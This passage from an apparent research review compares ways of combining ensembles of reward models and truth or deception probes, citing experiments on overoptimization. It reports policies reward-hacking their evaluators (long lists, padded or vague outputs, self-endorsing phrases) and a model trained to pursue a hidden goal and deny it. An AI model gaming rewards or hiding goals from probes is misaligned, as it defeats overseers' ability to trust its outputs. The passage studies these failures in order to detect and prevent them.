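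The formula behaves like a softened minimum. Well above the reference, further reward adds almost nothing to the score, while below it each point of reward lost lowers the score by about one point. The reference is therefore another setting to choose. In the earlier example, option A wins with a reference of 6, scoring −3.5 to B's −5.5, but raising the reference to 8 makes B win, −9.4 to −10.6. For helpfulness, Wang and his co-authors set the reference at the 85th percentile of rewards for the starting model's responses.

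Truth probes already output probabilities, so the equivalent is to multiply their scores. But helpfulness and harmlessness are different qualities, while the truth probes are all meant to measure the same thing. If five probes each give a statement 0.9, the product is 0.59, as though each score reflected a separate reason for doubt. Taking the $k$-th root of the product of $k$ scores removes this effect. The earlier scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20 then combine to 0.53, between the mean of 0.65 and the minimum of 0.20.

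### The reply that the minimum needs no tuning

Defenders of the minimum can point out that someone had to choose the weight in nearly every method cited in support of a penalty. Ghasemipour and colleagues picked MSG's two weights for each task by running the trained policies in the simulator. A developer of truth probes has no equivalent test, so a rule with nothing to adjust is attractive.

The minimum also gives the same answer whether the developer takes it before or after converting all the scores to probabilities, while the mean and the penalty can change. If three probes give probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20, averaging the probabilities gives 0.65, but averaging the raw scores and then converting the result gives 0.70.

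The other is duplication. Suppose a developer adds five near-copies of the member that gave B a 10, perhaps probes from neighbouring layers. The copies add no new information and don't change either option's minimum score. But they raise B's mean from 7 to 8.5, and a standard-deviation penalty now needs a weight of 0.93 instead of 0.32 for A to score higher. Producing many probes takes little effort, so this could easily happen by accident.

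Still, the minimum's caution depends on how many genuinely different members the ensemble has. A developer using probes therefore has to decide which ones to include, and including one bad probe can matter more than choosing a poor weight. Subtracting one standard deviation, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, could also serve as a default without tuning.

Labels would be of limited help in choosing how much to penalize disagreement between probes. To tune that penalty, a developer needs labelled statements on which the probes disagree. But those labels would also show which probes were wrong, so the developer could drop the faulty ones instead of tuning a penalty.

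## The case that shared errors defeat every rule

If every member of an ensemble overrates the same bad output by a similar amount, the mean, the minimum and the penalized score are all too high. On this view, the choice of rule matters less than whether the members make different mistakes. The main evidence comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who compared ensembles of more and less similar reward models and looked for errors that remained in both.

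### Reward models that agree only on familiar data

They trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, with different seeds, for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are factually consistent with the article. This gave 25 reward models per size for each task.

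On held-out data like the training data, the 25 models were about equally accurate. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4 percent accuracy on pairs of Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2 percent on dialogue (standard deviation 0.6 points). A developer with several truth probes that all pass the same checks is in much the same position.

The reward models' average scores were all 0.67 without selection, but they diverged when one model selected the summaries. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model gave those summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. The overestimate was therefore 0.25 when measured against the models with the same pretraining and 0.53 when measured against those with different pretraining. An ensemble that varies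 only the fine-tuning seed would have missed about half of the larger overestimate.

Reward models with different pretraining chose the same summary out of 16 only 40 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for models with the same pretraining. Reinforcement learning also reduced agreement about which outputs were better, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining. But all 25 models learned from the same text corpus and preference data, so even the larger estimate of 0.53 leaves out any mistakes caused by either.

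### How the rules compared

Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models, whose members differed either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. They measured the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a larger T5 reward model rated the selected response above one from the starting model. On Reddit summaries, with 3-billion-parameter reward models and 64 samples, selecting by the mean score of five models with different pretraining gave a win rate of 90.0 percent. The mean of five that differed only in fine-tuning gave 87.3 percent, and single reward models averaged 85.3 percent.

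The table gives win rates for the ensembles with different pretraining, using the best of 64 summaries or the best of 32 dialogue responses.

| Rule | Summaries: 220M | 770M | 3B | Dialogue: 220M | 770M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 72.1 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 81.6 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 73.1 | 84.7 | 89.5 | 74.8 | 77.9 | 79.7 |
| Median | 71.5 | 84.6 | 88.9 | 74.9 | 78.4 | 79.8 |
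| Minimum | 72.7 | 84.1 | 88.3 | 74.1 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Single reward model | 68.5 | 79.2 | 85.3 | 72.7 | 75.9 | 77.9 |

In five of the six columns, the mean came first and the minimum came last among the ensemble rules. In the sixth, which used the smallest reward models on summaries, the penalty and the minimum were slightly ahead of the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance among the members may be a bigger problem there. Every ensemble rule, including the minimum, beat the single models in every column. But on dialogue with the largest models, the minimum gained only 1.3 points over a single model, while the mean gained 3.7.

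The results only partly support the claim that the choice of members matters more than the choice of rule. On summaries with the largest models, the minimum over members with different pretraining scored 88.3, while the mean over members with shared pretraining scored 87.3. On dialogue, the minimum scored 79.2 and the mean 80.5, so the choice of rule mattered more there.

The reinforcement-learning experiments tested the mean, the median and the penalty, but not the minimum. With the smallest reward models on summaries, the outcome depended heavily on the weight of the KL penalty. The scores below are from the larger reward model.

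| Trained on | KL weight 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | −0.97 | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Mean, different pretraining | −0.96 | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation, different pretraining | −0.96 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.96 |

The uncertainty penalty did best at a KL weight of 0.03. At 0.01, which lets the policy move furthest, the ensembles lost most or all of their gains, and the uncertainty penalty did worse than the mean. These results are less favourable than those of Coste and colleagues, whose ensembles needed only a small KL penalty to stop overoptimization.

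The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on that data, to judge which responses were better. Its judgments also favoured the ensembles over single reward models, but they showed more overoptimization during reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's scores did. A shared error can therefore affect the evaluation as well as the ensemble.

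### Reward hacks that the ensembles did not stop

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared the trained policies' outputs with the preference data and found five large changes that the ensembles had not prevented:

- Dialogue responses turned into lists. About 8 percent of responses in the preference data were lists, whether raters had preferred or rejected them. After training on the ensemble, the share was about 50 percent.
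- Reddit summaries doubled in length, although raters had preferred only slightly longer ones.
- The longest passage that these summaries copied from the post also doubled. Raters had shown only a slight preference for copying.
- The news summaries, which training rewarded for factual consistency, became much shorter.
- They also left out most specific details, which Eisenstein and colleagues measured by the share of numbers in the text.

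In these tests, the ensemble's members had different pretraining, and the policy trained on their mean. We can infer that the results extend to the minimum because policies trained on the members separately changed in the same way. This inference is fairly strong for the lengths and the missing numbers. It's weaker for lists, because only three of the five members produced policies that reached about 50 percent. If the other two didn't score lists higher, the minimum might have limited lists, but nobody tested this.

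The factual summaries are the closest of these cases to truth probes, but they may not involve an error about truth. A summary with no numbers has fewer ways to be false, so a high score for factual consistency could be correct, but the reward measured nothing else. Selecting answers by a truth score could favour vague answers in the same way, and combining several accurate probes would not prevent it. Ensembles also helped least on this task, and it made little difference whether their members shared pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues think this is because writing less is a simple way to score well on all the reward models.

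### Why the members agree far from their data

Reward models can agree about outputs unlike anything in their training data, whereas the critics in offline reinforcement learning disagreed most about unfamiliar actions. To explain this, Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work on classifiers, which found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization can push outputs into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

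Suppose, for example, that longer responses were slightly better in the training data, and five reward models learned to add between 0.8 and 1.2 points per unit of extra length. For a response that is $t$ units longer than usual, the highest and lowest scores differ by $0.4t$, so disagreement grows with length. But the lowest score also rises, by $0.8t$, so a policy trained on the minimum would still write longer and longer responses. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean score would not stop this either, since the standard deviation cannot exceed $0.2t$.

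When the probes output probabilities, their disagreement all but disappears as $t$ grows. Five linear probes with the same slopes as before give scores from 0.69 to 0.77 at $t = 1$ and from 0.982 to 0.998 at $t = 5$. At $t = 10$, every score exceeds 0.999. The probes therefore look most certain, and agree most closely, on the statements furthest from their data.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already found that disagreement among ensemble members predicted error poorly. They started every member from the same pretrained language model, gave each a new random final layer, and fine-tuned each whole network on a different random half of a set of Reddit summary comparisons.

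They first used the ensemble to choose which comparisons to label. If disagreement marks what the members have not learned, labelling the comparisons they disagree on most should teach them more than labelling random ones. With a budget of 4,096 labels and a 417-million-parameter model, this method did not significantly improve on random choice. Two other ways of choosing did no better.

This could have been the fault of the selection method, so Gleave and Irving also tested the uncertainty estimates directly. They used a reward model trained on all the human data to generate labels with known probabilities, then compared each prediction's distance from those probabilities with the ensemble's disagreement. The rank correlation was 0.25 for three members and at most 0.36 for 42, which they describe as explaining about 13 percent of the variation in error. The ensemble's average predictions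 were nonetheless well calibrated, so good calibration on familiar data is weak evidence that disagreement will reveal mistakes.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. They also saw a trade-off, in that staying close to the pretrained model lets a reward model learn from few labels but keeps the members alike. The experiments with different pretraining seeds partly support this explanation, since separate pretraining helped but the members still shared many errors.

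Later work shows that reward models inherit biases from the pretrained models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models to score single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Meta's Llama models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Google's Gemma models to words about relationships, such as "love". The pretrained models differed in the same way, and the difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings.

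The members of an ensemble built only on Llama would therefore share this bias, so their agreement would not reveal it. Members built on different base models would at least disagree. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a smaller effect of the same kind, in which reward models rank text from their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models do.

Better ways of estimating uncertainty have not removed this dependence on the starting model. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four methods, including ensembles of small networks that, like truth probes, read a frozen language model's internal features. No method was best in every case, and the language model's size and prior training mattered most. The methods that relied on frozen features did much better when the language model had already been trained as a reward model. The comparison did not test the methods under optimization.

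### What the average converges to

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives a theorem about how much averaging can achieve. It starts from the policy that maximizes average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$. This policy has an exact form:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Let $r_1,\dots,r_n$ be reward models from separate training runs and $R_n$ their mean. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward over all the runs that the training procedure could have produced, and $r^*$ the gold reward. The proof has two steps:

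1. Similar rewards lead to policies of similar quality. The difference in gold reward between the policies for $R_n$ and $\bar r$ is at most
$$C_\beta \;\mathrm{sd}(r^*)\;\lVert R_n-\bar r\rVert,$$
where $\mathrm{sd}(r^*)$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward over the starting model's responses and the last factor is the root-mean-square difference between the two rewards on those responses.
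2. If the runs are independent, the expected difference between $R_n$ and $\bar r$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

So the policy trained on the mean approaches the policy for $\bar r$ as members are added. The latter is the best policy available at that KL penalty if $\bar r$ equals $r^*$, but if the training procedure is biased, adding members only brings the trained policy closer to the biased one.

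If every reward model overrates one response by $b$, the policy's odds of choosing it over a correctly scored response are $e^{b/\beta}$ times too high. With $b = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are 148 times too high, however many reward models the developer averages.

The theorem assumes that the reward models are independent draws from one distribution, that all rewards are bounded, and that the policy is exactly optimal for its reward and KL penalty. Reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model with different seeds can satisfy the independence assumption, but $\bar r$ then includes any bias they inherit from that pretrained model. Varying the pretraining seed averages over more of these biases, which is consistent with the higher win rates that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

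The assumption of an exactly optimal policy is harder to satisfy. In the same paper's experiments, best-of-n came close to the optimum, but PPO and two other common training methods fell well short. The bound may also be very loose when the KL penalty is weak, because for rewards between −1 and 1 the worst-case value of the constant $C_\beta$ rises from about 7 when $\beta$ is 1 to about 5 billion when $\beta$ is 0.1. The paper includes no experiments with ensembles, and the theorem concerns only the mean.

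### The minimum and the penalty keep the bias too

The corresponding result for the other rules needs no theorem. Write each member's score as $r_i(y) = r^*(y) + b(y) + u_i(y)$, where $b$ is the error that all members share and $u_i$ is the member's own error. Then

$$\min_i r_i(y) = r^*(y) + b(y) + \min_i u_i(y),$$

$$\bar r(y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{sd}_i\big(r_i(y)\big) = r^*(y) + b(y) + \bar u(y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{sd}_i\big(u_i(y)\big).$$

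Because the shared error is the same for every member, it shifts the minimum by its full amount and does not change the standard deviation.

Both rules can still reject an output with a shared error if the members' own errors on it are also large. Suppose a good response is worth 1 and a bad one is worth 0, but all five members overrate the bad one by 1.5. If the members' own errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 on both responses, the expected minimum is 0.65 for the good response and 1.15 for the bad one, so the bad one scores higher. If the standard deviation on the bad response is 1.0, its expected minimum falls to 0.34 and the good one scores higher. The minimum then gives the right answer because the members disagree for other reasons, not because it has corrected the shared error.

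No rule can detect a shared error from the scores alone. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this by adding an arbitrary amount $h(y)$ to the true quality of each response and subtracting it from every ensemble member's error. The scores and the disagreement between members stay the same, but the shared error changes. For example, the earlier probe scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 could belong to a true statement or a false one. Telling the two apart requires outside evidence, such as labels, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

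### Removing some of the errors

The usual reply is that an ensemble can be useful without removing every error. On Reddit summaries, the best ensemble in Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison failed to beat the starting model on 10.0 percent of prompts, about a third fewer than the 14.7 percent for a single reward model.

Taking the minimum can help probes in a similar way. Suppose each of five probes accepts 10 percent of falsehoods, and half of these mistakes are on falsehoods that all five accept. If their other mistakes are independent, all five will almost never make one on the same falsehood. The minimum therefore accepts about 5 percent of falsehoods, half as many as a single probe. Adding more probes that accept the same shared falsehoods would not lower this rate further.

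For the mean, the limit depends on how strongly the errors correlate. If $k$ members have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is only as precise as that of

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent members. With $\rho = 0.5$, five members are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of members is worth more than 2. When Afrin and Shihab tested four real reward models, they were worth about 1.5. This may be an underestimate, because Afrin and Shihab used another learned model as the standard of quality, and any noise in that standard looks like an error that all the members share.

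They also compared the rules on 120 grade-school mathematics problems, where correctness is easy to check. Five reward models each scored 32 answers per problem from a very small language model. The top-ranked answer was correct on 13 problems under both the minimum and the uncertainty penalty, on 12 under the mean, and on 9 under the best single reward model, which they had chosen on separate data. A difference of one problem is too small to show which ensemble rule is best. The ensemble selected correct answers slightly more often than the average single model, by 2.8 percentage points, and overstated the quality of its choices much less.

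These gains may not last under heavy optimization. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model on similar mathematics problems without using the correct answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. With one evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and to add phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

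They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators built on different model families, and accuracy still collapsed. This is strong evidence against relying on different developers' models to make different mistakes, since these evaluators judged correctness, as truth probes are meant to. But they did not test taking the minimum reward. Rentschler and Roberts report that most of the evaluators accepted the faulty answers, so under the minimum, one evaluator that rejected them might have been enough to stop the collapse.

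A small amount of outside evidence did largely prevent the collapse. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answer for 10 percent of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with only 1 percent it fell slightly. The model could no longer use the same phrases to earn a reward on every problem, because the evaluator could check some of its answers against the correct ones.

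## Whether several truth probes make different mistakes

How much the minimum rule helps depends on how often the probes are wrong about the same statement. Suppose two probes each accept 10 percent of false statements. If their mistakes are independent, they both accept 1 percent. If the mistakes have a correlation of $\phi$, the share is

$$0.1^2 + \phi \times 0.1 \times 0.9,$$

which is 5.5 percent when $\phi$ is 0.5 and 10 percent when it is 1. The correlation affects the cost too. If each probe also rejects 10 percent of true statements, the minimum rejects 19 percent of them when the mistakes are independent, 14.5 percent when $\phi$ is 0.5 and 10 percent when it is 1. Two probes with identical mistakes make the minimum harmless and useless.

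Taking the minimum of the probes' scores catches a falsehood only if at least one candidate probe rejects it. Someone who expects the probes to share errors will object that no candidate rejects the falsehoods that matter most, such as common misconceptions.

### Reasons to expect shared mistakes

The candidate probes usually read activations from a single language model. If that model has learned a falsehood as a fact, its activations may contain nothing that marks it as false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept this limit and train their probes to detect only statements that the model believes to be false.

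Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so, while it behaved normally with free users. The probes separated false denials to business customers from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.997. For false denials to free users, the AUROC fell to 0.75, and the probes caught only 2 percent of them at a 2 percent false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that with free users the model may in some sense believe it has no hidden goal. If so, another probe on the same activations would not have helped.

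Training labels are another source of error that probes share. People can label easy statements confidently, but on those statements the truth matches what well-informed people believe. A probe for human belief therefore fits the labels as well as a probe for truth, whatever its layer or fitting method. Contrast-consistent search uses no labels but has the same problem. People who believe a statement usually reject its negation, so human belief also passes the method's consistency test.

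A probe may similarly learn a mixture of truth and compliance with instructions, because when a model is following instructions to answer correctly, the true answer is also the instructed one. If the instructions later call for a false answer, the probe's AUROC can fall below chance even though the activations still encode the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore recommends fitting truth probes on both compliant and deceptive contexts when labelled deceptive examples exist. Several probes fitted only on compliant contexts could fall below chance together.

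### Reasons to expect different mistakes

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) warns that probes trained on one or a few datasets may overfit those datasets' accidental features. Probes trained on city names could overfit different features from probes trained on number comparisons, so the two may fail on different statements.

Unsupervised probes can differ even more because no labels tie them to a particular feature. A developer can collect the activation differences between the "Yes" and "No" versions of many questions and compute their principal components. The first component is the direction along which the differences vary most, and each later one is the direction at right angles to all earlier ones that captures the most remaining variation. If the first follows political leaning, a later one may follow factual accuracy. Probes built from these components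 would then make very different mistakes, but most of them would not be truth probes.

### How closely probes agree in practice

Direct measurements are scarce, but published estimates from layer probes allow a calculation. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, fitted a probe at every layer of six language models with between 28 and 64 layers. They tested the probes on three collections of labelled statements. They modelled each score as the average for its class (true or false), plus a shift common to all layers for that statement, plus noise specific to the layer. If the shift has variance $\sigma_\alpha^2$ and the noise $\sigma_\xi^2$, two layers' deviations from the class average have a correlation of

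$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2+\sigma_\xi^2}.$$

Their estimates imply values of $\rho$ between about 0.37 and 0.64. Under the formula for the effective number of members, an entire stack of layer probes is then equivalent to only 1.5 to 2.6 independent probes, not much more than the 1.5 that Afrin and Shihab found for four reward models. This estimate is rough because the model treats all layers alike. Part of the common shift may also reflect how clear-cut a statement is, rather than a mistake.

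Probes within one layer are at least as redundant. Guo and colleagues fitted a probe to every attention head in three models, and the correlation between heads in the same layer averaged 0.65 to 0.75, depending on the model. Accurate probes should agree about truth, so these figures don't measure shared error alone. But averaging the five best heads in each layer instead of using only the best one changed the AUROC by at most 0.001.

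Changing the fitting method adds little variety either. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared logistic regression, a support vector machine, the difference in means and a small nonlinear network. They trained each on affirmative statements about six topics and tested it on the negated versions. From Llama 2 13B Chat upwards, the choice of method made a negligible difference.

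The choice of language model mattered far more. With Llama 2 7B the probes failed on all six topics, and with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B they succeeded on all six, though success meant only an AUROC above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. A developer with the smaller model could have fitted all four kinds of probe and seen them agree, even though they all failed on negation in every topic.

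Such transfer tests are indirect evidence about whether truth directions agree. Many directions can separate the same statements, so a probe may transfer well even if its direction is far from the one the new dataset would have produced. The angle between two directions is also inconclusive, because even a small difference between them can make the probes' scores diverge if real statements vary strongly along that difference. For a method that takes the minimum score across probes, the most useful measurement is how often two probes accept the same falsehood.

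Probes for dishonesty show more variety. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 16 probes on the same layer of Gemma 2 9B with the same set of factual statements. Each probe learned to tell an honest instruction from a dishonest one, and only the kind of dishonesty differed, ranging from white lies to forgery. Fifteen of the probes fell into three groups by how their scores correlated. The average correlation within each group was 0.85 for one group of six, 0.53 for another six, and 0.59 for a group of three. The probe for counterfeiting fit none of them.

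Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7 percent for the layer and 2.5 percent for the factual statements. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0, 5.8 and 4.5 percent. AUROC measures how well each probe performed overall, so these results don't show which cases each probe got wrong. They still suggest that a developer who wants different probes should vary the contrast the probes learn from before varying the layer.

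Having a variety of probes was useful in practice. Over ten datasets, a standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, while the best specialized probe for each dataset, chosen with hindsight, averaged 0.797. On a set of lies told under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than chance, and a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

Taking the minimum of several honesty scores would let one specialized probe catch a lie that the others missed, but it would also keep every probe's false alarms. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and it answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies correctly did not. Taking the minimum would have wrongly flagged the answer too. Natarajan and colleagues recommend considering ensembles of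 specialized probes but leave testing them to future work.

### Ensembles of unsupervised probes

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding tests of combined truth probes in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They hoped that if an unsupervised method found several prominent features, at least one would be the right one. They mostly used Llama 3.1 8B, but they used the 70-billion-parameter version for questions with no factual answer and both versions for computer commands.

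Their ensembles contained 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or the leading principal components. If probe $j$ has direction $\theta_j$ and $\hat h^+$ and $\hat h^-$ are the centred activations for the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question, the combined score is

$$S = \sum_j w_j\,\theta_j\cdot(\hat h^+ - \hat h^-).$$

Like a plain average, this sum is itself a single linear probe, so the two weighting schemes are two ways of choosing one direction:

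- Consensus weighting uses no labels. It adds the probes one at a time. A probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples and −1 otherwise, which stops the probes from cancelling out.
- Easy-to-hard weighting uses labelled comparisons of numbers, such as whether one number is larger than another. A probe with an AUROC of $A_j$ on these gets a weight proportional to $e^{(A_j-0.5)/0.1}$.

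Under easy-to-hard weighting, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the comparisons gets about 55 times the weight of a probe at chance. But if the other 127 probes are all at chance, together they still get 70 percent of the weight.

Canavan and colleagues compared these ensembles with single probes and with prompting on tasks where something other than truth is prominent, the training examples are lopsided, or no factual answer exists.

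| Task | Difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem | A professor in the prompt endorses a random answer | Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points |
| Same | Extra punctuation in one solution | Most stayed within 5 points |
| Same | One solution in the past or future tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| Judge whether a political statement is factually correct | Political leaning | Only the principal-component ensembles followed accuracy more than leaning |
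| Judge whether a comment is sexually explicit | Toxicity | All the probes followed toxicity about as much or more |
| Rank safe computer commands above malicious ones | At least 99 percent of the training examples are safe | No AUROC above 0.75, except for a single probe trained on number comparisons (0.87 on the 70B model) |
| Score mathematics solutions and political opinions together | Opinions have no factual answer | Every method was overconfident about the opinions |

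The political statements are the best evidence here that probes can make usefully different mistakes. The first principal component alone followed political leaning, and adding later components shifted the balance towards factual accuracy. But the same approach failed on the comments, and a developer without labels could not have known which case applied.

To measure overconfidence, Canavan and colleagues mixed equal numbers of scores for mathematics solutions and political opinions and calculated

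$$\frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(\text{mathematics})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{mixture})}.$$

This measure is near 100 percent if the opinions all get middling scores and 50 percent if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60 percent, but the methods failed in different ways. Contrast-consistent search learned to distinguish mathematics from politics, while one prompting method, according to Canavan and colleagues' own summary, classified all politically liberal answers as correct.

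They also tried scaling the probes so that every probe's scores had the same variance on the training set, to stop a few probes from dominating the sum. The scaling made performance worse on the problems with the professor's cue.

These results are weak evidence about the minimum. A weighted sum can tolerate many useless members, because their scores partly cancel or get small weights, but the minimum can't. Even if each of 128 probes accepted 95 percent of true statements and their mistakes were independent, they would unanimously accept only 0.14 percent of true statements. Random directions are much less accurate than such probes. The hope that at least one probe is right resembles the argument for the minimum, but testing that hope with the minimum would require a short list of probes that had each passed some check.

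Canavan and colleagues also warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because developers most need unsupervised methods when they have no labels to check the results against.

### Other ways of combining probes

Averaging works well when statements resemble the training data. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the mean score over all layers beat the single layer that did best on the training data in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, raising the average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.897. A weighted average with weights fitted to the data reached 0.896. When the weights were fitted on one sixteenth of the data, its AUROC was as much as 0.092 below that of the plain mean.

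Guo and colleagues also tried the median and a mean that drops the most extreme tenth of the scores. In nine comparisons, neither differed from the plain mean by more than 0.003. In another test, they gave a classifier the mean and four other statistics, including the gap between the highest and lowest layer scores. That gap measures disagreement, so the classifier could have learned something close to an uncertainty penalty. The extra statistics improved the AUROC by at most 0.006.

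They did not test the minimum alone, but their model allows a rough prediction. Suppose 32 layers separate true from false statements equally well, and within each class, half of each score's variance comes from a normally distributed shift shared by all layers and half from independent normal noise. If the mean has an AUROC of 0.842, a typical value on their hardest dataset, the median should have about 0.840 and the minimum about 0.820. The prediction for the median fits what they measured. Real layers are not equally good, so the minimum could fall further below the mean than this. On familiar statements, the minimum would probably be somewhat worse than the mean, so any advantage would have to come from unfamiliar ones.

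Hollinsworth and colleagues also averaged layer probes. They trained probes on up to 153,000 transcripts, half of which contained a falsehood, and used them to detect AI agents secretly pursuing a side task. One design fitted a linear probe at each of six layers and averaged their probabilities. Two others used all six layers jointly. On most of the larger models, the designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. On Kimi K3, the average of linear probes scored 0.89 and the joint designs 0.98. The joint designs also used more of the text, so this gap doesn't show that averaging lowered the score.

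Some results suggest that probes do not all simply follow the model's output. Models developed in China often repeat false official positions on politically sensitive questions. On all but the smallest of the models tested, every probe design separated these answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The probes agreed with one another and were right when the model's written answer was wrong.

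A probe can also join forces with the model's own answer. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, took a weighted average of the two probabilities,

$$p = \lambda\,p_{\text{probe}} + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{answer}},$$

and chose $\lambda$ on 500 labelled examples per dataset. They used two older language models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and three question-answering datasets. The combination beat the probe alone in four of six cases. The largest gain was on science questions with GPT-J, where the model's answers were 84.1 percent accurate, the probe 88.6 percent and the combination 90.5 percent. The other three gains were between 0.2 and 0.9 points.

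The combination helped because the probe and the answers failed on different questions. On two of the datasets, the answer was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse. When they disagreed, at least one of them usually had low confidence. A prompted answer may therefore differ more from the probes already in an ensemble than a probe from another layer would. It also reintroduces errors that probes are meant to avoid, such as repeating misconceptions, but under the minimum these errors could only make the ensemble reject true statements, not accept falsehoods that the probes had rejected.

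In *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way*, Scoville, Gao and colleagues (2024) chose the most confident probe rather than the most cautious. They trained nine small nonlinear probes without labels, each with the examples in a different order, and kept the one with the largest total of $|p - 0.5|$ over the whole dataset. This worked better than letting the nine vote. The tasks were sentiment analysis and legal classification, where the answer is usually in the text.

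On legal contracts, training nine probes and keeping the most confident one, rather than training just one, raised the average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) from 70.4 to 80.1 with Llama 3 8B, but only from 93.1 to 93.4 with Mistral 7B. So repeated training can produce quite different unsupervised probes on one model and nearly equivalent ones on another. Choosing by confidence helped on these tasks, but a probe that detected political leaning could be just as confident as one that detected truth.

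### Training probes to differ

A developer could train for variety directly. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) propose this for classifiers in general in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Their method trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled examples, while an extra term in the loss pushes their predictions on unlabelled examples towards statistical independence. A few additional labels then decide which classifier to keep. The term is the mutual information between two classifiers' predictions $a$ and $b$,

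$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

It is zero when the predictions are independent. If two classifiers each accept half of the examples, it is largest when they always agree or always disagree, so a classifier that reverses another's predictions scores no better than one that copies them.

For truth probes, the unlabelled statements would need to include some for which truth and rival properties, such as human belief, imply different labels. If people judge every unlabelled statement correctly, the method cannot separate truth from human belief. If the statements include common misconceptions, one probe might track belief and another truth.

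But the method is better suited to choosing one probe than to taking the minimum of all of them. Two probes that both track truth give almost the same verdicts, so the extra term for independence drives one of them away from truth. Suppose it makes three probes fully independent, where one is perfect and the other two each accept half of the statements, whether true or false. The minimum then accepts no falsehoods, but only a quarter of the true statements. A weaker push towards independence might leave several fairly accurate probes with different mistakes. EDAC needed a similar balance, since too much diversity among its critics lowered its scores.

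### The missing test

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the minimum over truth probes, though a small one inside a larger study could easily escape notice. The experiment would not be expensive, because fitting linear probes costs little once the activations are available. It could run as follows:

1. Fit a few dozen probes to one language model, varying the layer, the training statements and the contrast that the probes learn. Keep those that reach a high AUROC, such as 0.95, on held-out easy statements, and draw ensembles of two, five and ten from them.
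2. Collect harder statements with known answers on which truth separates from the features most likely to replace it. These could include negations, "smaller than" comparisons, common misconceptions, and mathematics answers that a professor in the prompt endorses.
3. Check that the model knows the answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a question in one of their tests only if the model gave the same answer ten times out of ten without pressure. A similar filter would separate the probes' mistakes from the model's own ignorance, provided that the repeated answer is also correct.
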